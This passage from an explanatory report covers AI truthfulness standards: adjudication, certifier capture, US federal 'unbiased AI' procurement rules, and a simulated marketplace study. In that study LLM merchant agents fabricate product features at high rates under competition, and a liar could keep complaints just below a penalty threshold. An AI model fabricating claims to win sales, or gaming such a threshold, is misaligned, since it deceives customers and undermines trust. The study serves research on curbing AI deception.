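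Adjudicators would see real conversations, which avoids some of these problems, but they would need a record of what the AI told people and enough staff to handle complaints. Evans and colleagues suggest handling most complaints with a cheap automatic check that aims to predict what a full investigation would decide, and sending the difficult ones to experts or a jury. They also suggest that consumer groups try to provoke falsehoods from released systems and publish what they find.

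If AI knows more than its judges, certifiers would have as much trouble checking its answers as everyone else. They would have to approve a system's training method instead of its individual answers, or use AI they already trusted to check other systems.

### Why the rule could be stricter for AI than for people

Punishing people for every careless falsehood would be oppressive, but Evans and colleagues think AI is different, partly because the usual restraints on lying are weaker for AI. A person who lies risks disgrace, and a company that wants its staff to lie to millions of people risks one of them exposing it. An AI system has no social standing to lose, and its owner can use it to deceive people on a huge scale without involving anyone who might report the deception.

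A strict rule may also have fewer drawbacks when applied to AI than to people. Investigators could record and check everything a system tells the public, which would be intolerable surveillance if done to people. Developers might eventually build systems that can't lie even when their owners want them to. People would still be free to lie, joke and hold unpopular opinions.

Evans and colleagues discuss the drawbacks of such a rule. Some falsehoods are useful, such as those an undercover police officer tells, so the rule might need exceptions. Expensive compliance could keep small companies out, and established ones might then lobby to keep it expensive. A high standard would also lead people to trust AI more, so the few falsehoods that got through could do more damage.

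### Who decides what is true

The most serious objection is that whoever controls the certifiers can decide what AI is allowed to tell people. Evans and colleagues raise this objection and mention the Ministry of Truth in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. They imagine a government appointing sympathetic judges, whose rulings become precedents. If the judges use AI that the same body has already certified as truthful, the original bias could last a long time.

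They would treat any ban on a properly caveated opinion as a sign that the system was going wrong. An AI should be able to state a view and add that the official adjudicator would probably consider it false. They also want rulings to rest on evidence instead of precedent, so that evaluators can correct old mistakes.

Having several independent evaluators would make it harder for one group to control them all. But Evans and colleagues acknowledge that it also gives an interest group more chances to capture one. Developers could then take their systems to whichever certifier was most lenient. A decentralised body, run more like Wikipedia, might be harder to capture.

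Standards could also be voluntary. A developer would earn and display a certificate, and anyone who distrusted the certifier could ignore it. This limits the damage from a captured certifier, but a voluntary certificate deters falsehood only if customers care about it. Evans and colleagues doubt that they will care enough without strong social expectations. They compare lying to corruption, which persists in many countries even though customers would presumably prefer honest companies. A compulsory standard would work even where customers liked the convenient falsehood, but capturing it would do much more harm.

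### The US government as a customer

In July 2025 President Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which set two conditions for the language models that federal agencies buy. That December, the White House budget office issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), which explains how to apply the conditions.

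The first condition, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. This is close to Evans and colleagues' standard, since it concerns what the model tells people. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires that developers not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. This condition depends on the developer's intention, a question Evans and colleagues wanted to avoid.

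The guidance required agencies to put both conditions into new contracts and to update their purchasing rules by 11 March 2026. Vendors must supply an acceptable-use policy, a description of the model, help for users and a way to report bad answers. An agency can ask for more, including the instructions given to the model, its scores on honesty tests, and any changes made to comply with another government's rules. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract. The guidance exempts national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply the conditions there too. It expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

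Agencies have gradually turned this into contract terms. The Department of Energy (2026) issued instructions to its buyers in May. The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the government, published a draft clause in March that would add the two conditions to its contracts, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026). Industry objected to the draft, and Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes a revised version from June, which would give a contractor written notice and a chance to fix a breach before losing the contract for cause. An association of government suppliers was still commenting on it as a proposal in August.

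The Pentagon went further in October with guidance that provides standard contract wording and gives a contractor 15 business days to respond to a written notice about a suspect answer, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. Compliance is mandatory, though buyers can adapt the wording to the complexity and risk of a purchase.

These rules give vendors a financial reason to avoid falsehoods the government objects to, but they are much weaker as a test of truth. The budget office's guidance gives agencies no method for settling disputes over whether an answer is true, and it relies heavily on documents that vendors write about their own models. Merve Hickok (2026) criticised it in Lawfare for letting vendors evaluate themselves and doing too little about existing contracts.

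The order also illustrates the capture problem. Its examples of ideological bias include "diversity, equity, and inclusion", according to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), so a politician has singled out one side's ideas in a rule that is supposed to be neutral. The many agencies that will apply the rule aren't the independent evaluators that Evans and colleagues had in mind, because the officials who run them answer to the same president. A vendor that wants to keep its contracts with such a large customer has a reason to give convenient falsehoods instead of accurate answers that the administration might call ideological.

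The rules create that risk, but showing that it has happened would take evidence about disputed answers. The order has some of the limits that Evans and colleagues recommend. It applies only to what the government buys, and it still allows a model to give a partisan view when a user asks for one. But a provider that sells one model to everybody might train it to suit the government, and other customers would then get the same answers.

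### Making lies cost sales

A marketplace can discourage falsehoods without appointing anyone to decide what is true, if misled customers complain. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated online market where AI agents wrote product listings for competing merchants. The products came from the real catalogues of 3,350 brands. Each agent saw only some of a product's true features, and the researchers counted an added feature as fabricated if the full catalogue entry didn't support it.

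Agents told to be honest still had fabrication rates of 63–80% under competitive pressure. The researchers tried six wordings, including a strict order and an ethical appeal. Only a warning that lies would damage the merchant's reputation helped much, and only with two of the four models, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Those two still had rates of 48% and 43% when told to win at all costs. Lying would also have been profitable, because AI models acting as shoppers strongly preferred listings with invented features.

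The proposed remedy lowers a merchant's star rating when complaints rise, and a lower rating means fewer sales. The marketplace doesn't know which complaints are justified, since some satisfied customers complain by mistake. It therefore ignores complaints up to a threshold and penalises only the excess:

penalty = c × (1 + λr) × (complaint rate − threshold),

or zero if the complaint rate is below the threshold. Here c sets the overall severity, r is the merchant's reputation from 0 to 1, and λ makes the penalty harsher for merchants with good reputations. Yang and colleagues set λ at about 3.6, so the same excess costs a top-rated merchant 4.6 times as much as one with no reputation. They do this because they assume that customers check a trusted merchant's claims less carefully and so complain less often when misled.

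In the simulation, about 5% of satisfied customers complained, which was below the 7.5% threshold, so an honest merchant received no penalty. Suppose a merchant misleads 30% of its customers and 60% of those complain (both figures are hypothetical). Its complaint rate is 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 5%, or 21.5%, which is 14 percentage points above the threshold. Its rating falls even though the marketplace hasn't checked any of its claims.

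Honest merchants kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 91% under a flat penalty without a threshold and 96% under each of three established ways of scoring reputation. The new rule also gave the best overall result for customers and honest merchants with all four models.

The penalty worked mostly by taking sales away from liars. On its own, it barely changed what the agents wrote. They fabricated much less only when the researchers added a short note after each fall in a merchant's rating, telling the agent to reconsider whatever might have caused it. The note didn't mention honesty. When the agents also kept the lesson in memory, fabrication settled at 20% for Llama 3.3 and 16% for Gemma 3. A general note at the same moments had almost no effect, so the improvement didn't come from just pausing to reflect.

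A real marketplace might not be able to add such notes to its merchants' software. But once lying became unprofitable, merchants would have their own reason to use the notes or to train their agents on sales. All four models are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may link a falling rating to their own claims without help.

Setting the threshold is a more basic difficulty. The marketplace has to know how often satisfied customers complain, which Yang and colleagues suggest estimating from the merchants with the fewest complaints. They assume that nearly honest merchants are the largest group, but their own agents mostly fabricated when competition was fierce. If nearly every merchant lies, the lowest complaint rates will include justified complaints, and the marketplace will set the threshold too high. In that case, the researchers suggest using an even lower part of the range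 of complaint rates, or a known rate of mistaken complaints if there is one.

A liar can also stay under the threshold. In the example, if the merchant had a top rating and only 13% of its misled customers complained, its complaint rate would be 7.4%, and it would escape the penalty for trusted merchants, however harsh. In the simulation, a liar that calculated perfectly could mislead about 2.3% of customers without penalty, or 12.5% if mistaken complaints were four times as common. But agents told to try this miscalculated and lost their reputations.

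The method therefore suits products whose faults customers discover, such as a jacket that turns out not to be waterproof. Almost nobody misled about the ginkgo capsules would complain, so the seller's complaint rate would look like an honest merchant's. A marketplace would need outside evidence, such as the trial, and someone it trusted to decide what the trial showed.
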